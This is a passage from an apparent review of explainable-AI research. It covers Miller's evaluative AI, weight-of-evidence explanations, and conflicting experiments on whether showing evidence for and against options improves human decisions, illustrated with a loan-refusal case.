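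The evidence for this design is thin. Zhu and colleagues point to products such as Google's NotebookLM, which can produce audio summaries for different audiences from the same documents, but these show only that parts of the mechanism exist. The team evaluated the design by reasoning through two hypothetical cases, and they warn that designers who judge their own designs are prone to confirmation bias. Nobody in the study used a shared record, so the study can't show whether such a record would make explanations more honest or easier to understand.

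### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes changing the system's purpose. Miller imagines two friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Asked which they would prefer, only three people in an audience of more than a hundred chose Bluster. That result is unsurprising given the names alone, but Miller's complaint is serious. Most explainable systems behave like Bluster, a pattern that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, calls "recommend and defend".

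Miller includes contrastive explanations in this criticism, even though Miller's earlier review did much to popularize them. Miller calls an answer to "why A rather than B?" persuasive because it supports the recommendation, A, and counts against the alternative, B. It doesn't offer evidence against A or compare B with a third option.

Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against whichever option the user wants to examine. It may narrow the options first, but it doesn't necessarily recommend one. In Miller's example, a system for diagnosing skin lesions reduces seven possible conditions to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the system lists the lesion's location, color, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent color change as evidence against it. Palod and colleagues tested similar two-sided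 explanations, but theirs accompanied an answer that the AI had already given.

A numerical version comes from Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*. They use the weight of evidence, which compares how common an observation is when a hypothesis is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false:

weight = log [P(observation | hypothesis) / P(observation | not hypothesis)]

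Suppose 20% of the lender's past borrowers who repaid had lived at their address for a year or less, compared with 40% of those who defaulted. A short stay then has a weight of log(0.2 / 0.4) ≈ −0.69 for the hypothesis that the applicant will repay, so it is evidence against repayment. The comparison is always between people who repaid and people who didn't, which leaves the lender less room to choose a convenient reference case. Le and colleagues also let the user decide how much each piece of evidence counts, so a loan officer who thought it unfair to consider time at an address could disregard it.

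This would suit the officer, who still has a decision to make. It would help the refused applicant much less, because the applicant wants to know why the lender said no. The weight of −0.69 describes past borrowers and doesn't show how the lender's formula treats the address. Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore, but accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale, which would include most consumer loans.

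Experiments on evaluative AI have given conflicting results. Le and colleagues ran two experiments in which people judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for it, some saw only that evidence, and some saw the evidence for all three prices with no prediction. The last group made more accurate decisions than the other two. Compared with people who saw the prediction, they were less likely to match it when it was wrong, but also slightly less likely to match it when it was right. Their comments suggest that they paid more attention to the evidence and less to what they already knew about houses.

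*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. Its 375 German participants estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. The evidence came from SHAP and was presented as charts and text. Kornowicz scored each estimate by its squared distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. An estimate of 80% scored (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the person did earn more than the median and 0.64 if not. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

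| Group | People | Average score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's estimate only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| AI's estimate and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The last group used evaluative AI as Miller describes it, and had the worst average. But the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.154), so the experiment doesn't show that the design makes people less accurate. The scores were noisy because each person made four estimates, and the AI, at 0.178, wasn't much better than people working alone. All three groups with evidence were significantly slower than the two without it.

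Participants with any kind of AI help also mentioned fewer facts when they described how they decided. People without AI mentioned about three on average, while the evaluative AI group mentioned 1.6. Kornowicz takes this as a possible sign that people let the AI do some of their thinking, which evaluative AI was supposed to prevent.

Differences between the two studies might explain their conflicting results. Le and colleagues showed some evidence by default and used six facts about each house, while Kornowicz hid the evidence behind two buttons and used 20 facts. Both tested laypeople on low-stakes tasks, which is not the setting Miller had in mind. So far there is some evidence that showing both sides can help people judge, but no good evidence that it does so reliably.

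### Full data on demand

Masters and colleagues recommend that explanations contain only relevant information and that people be able to get the full data behind a decision on request. They also advise designers to avoid human-like qualities. They tested their guidelines together, through the agent with the plain table, and don't report a separate test of access to the full data, so its effect is unknown.

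Kornowicz's experiment suggests that many people wouldn't look at the evidence. Of the 91 participants who had to request it, only 57 (63%) opened it in every round, although they had read instructions about it, it was one click away, and accurate estimates could earn them up to £6. An applicant who reads that a missed payment led to the refusal has less reason to look at the evidence, and may not understand it if the model has hundreds of inputs.

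Making the full record available on request could still restrain the lender, because only a few people need to check it. A sentence in the letter about the address would help most applicants more than a link to the record, but the link would let a consumer group check whether the sentence was true.
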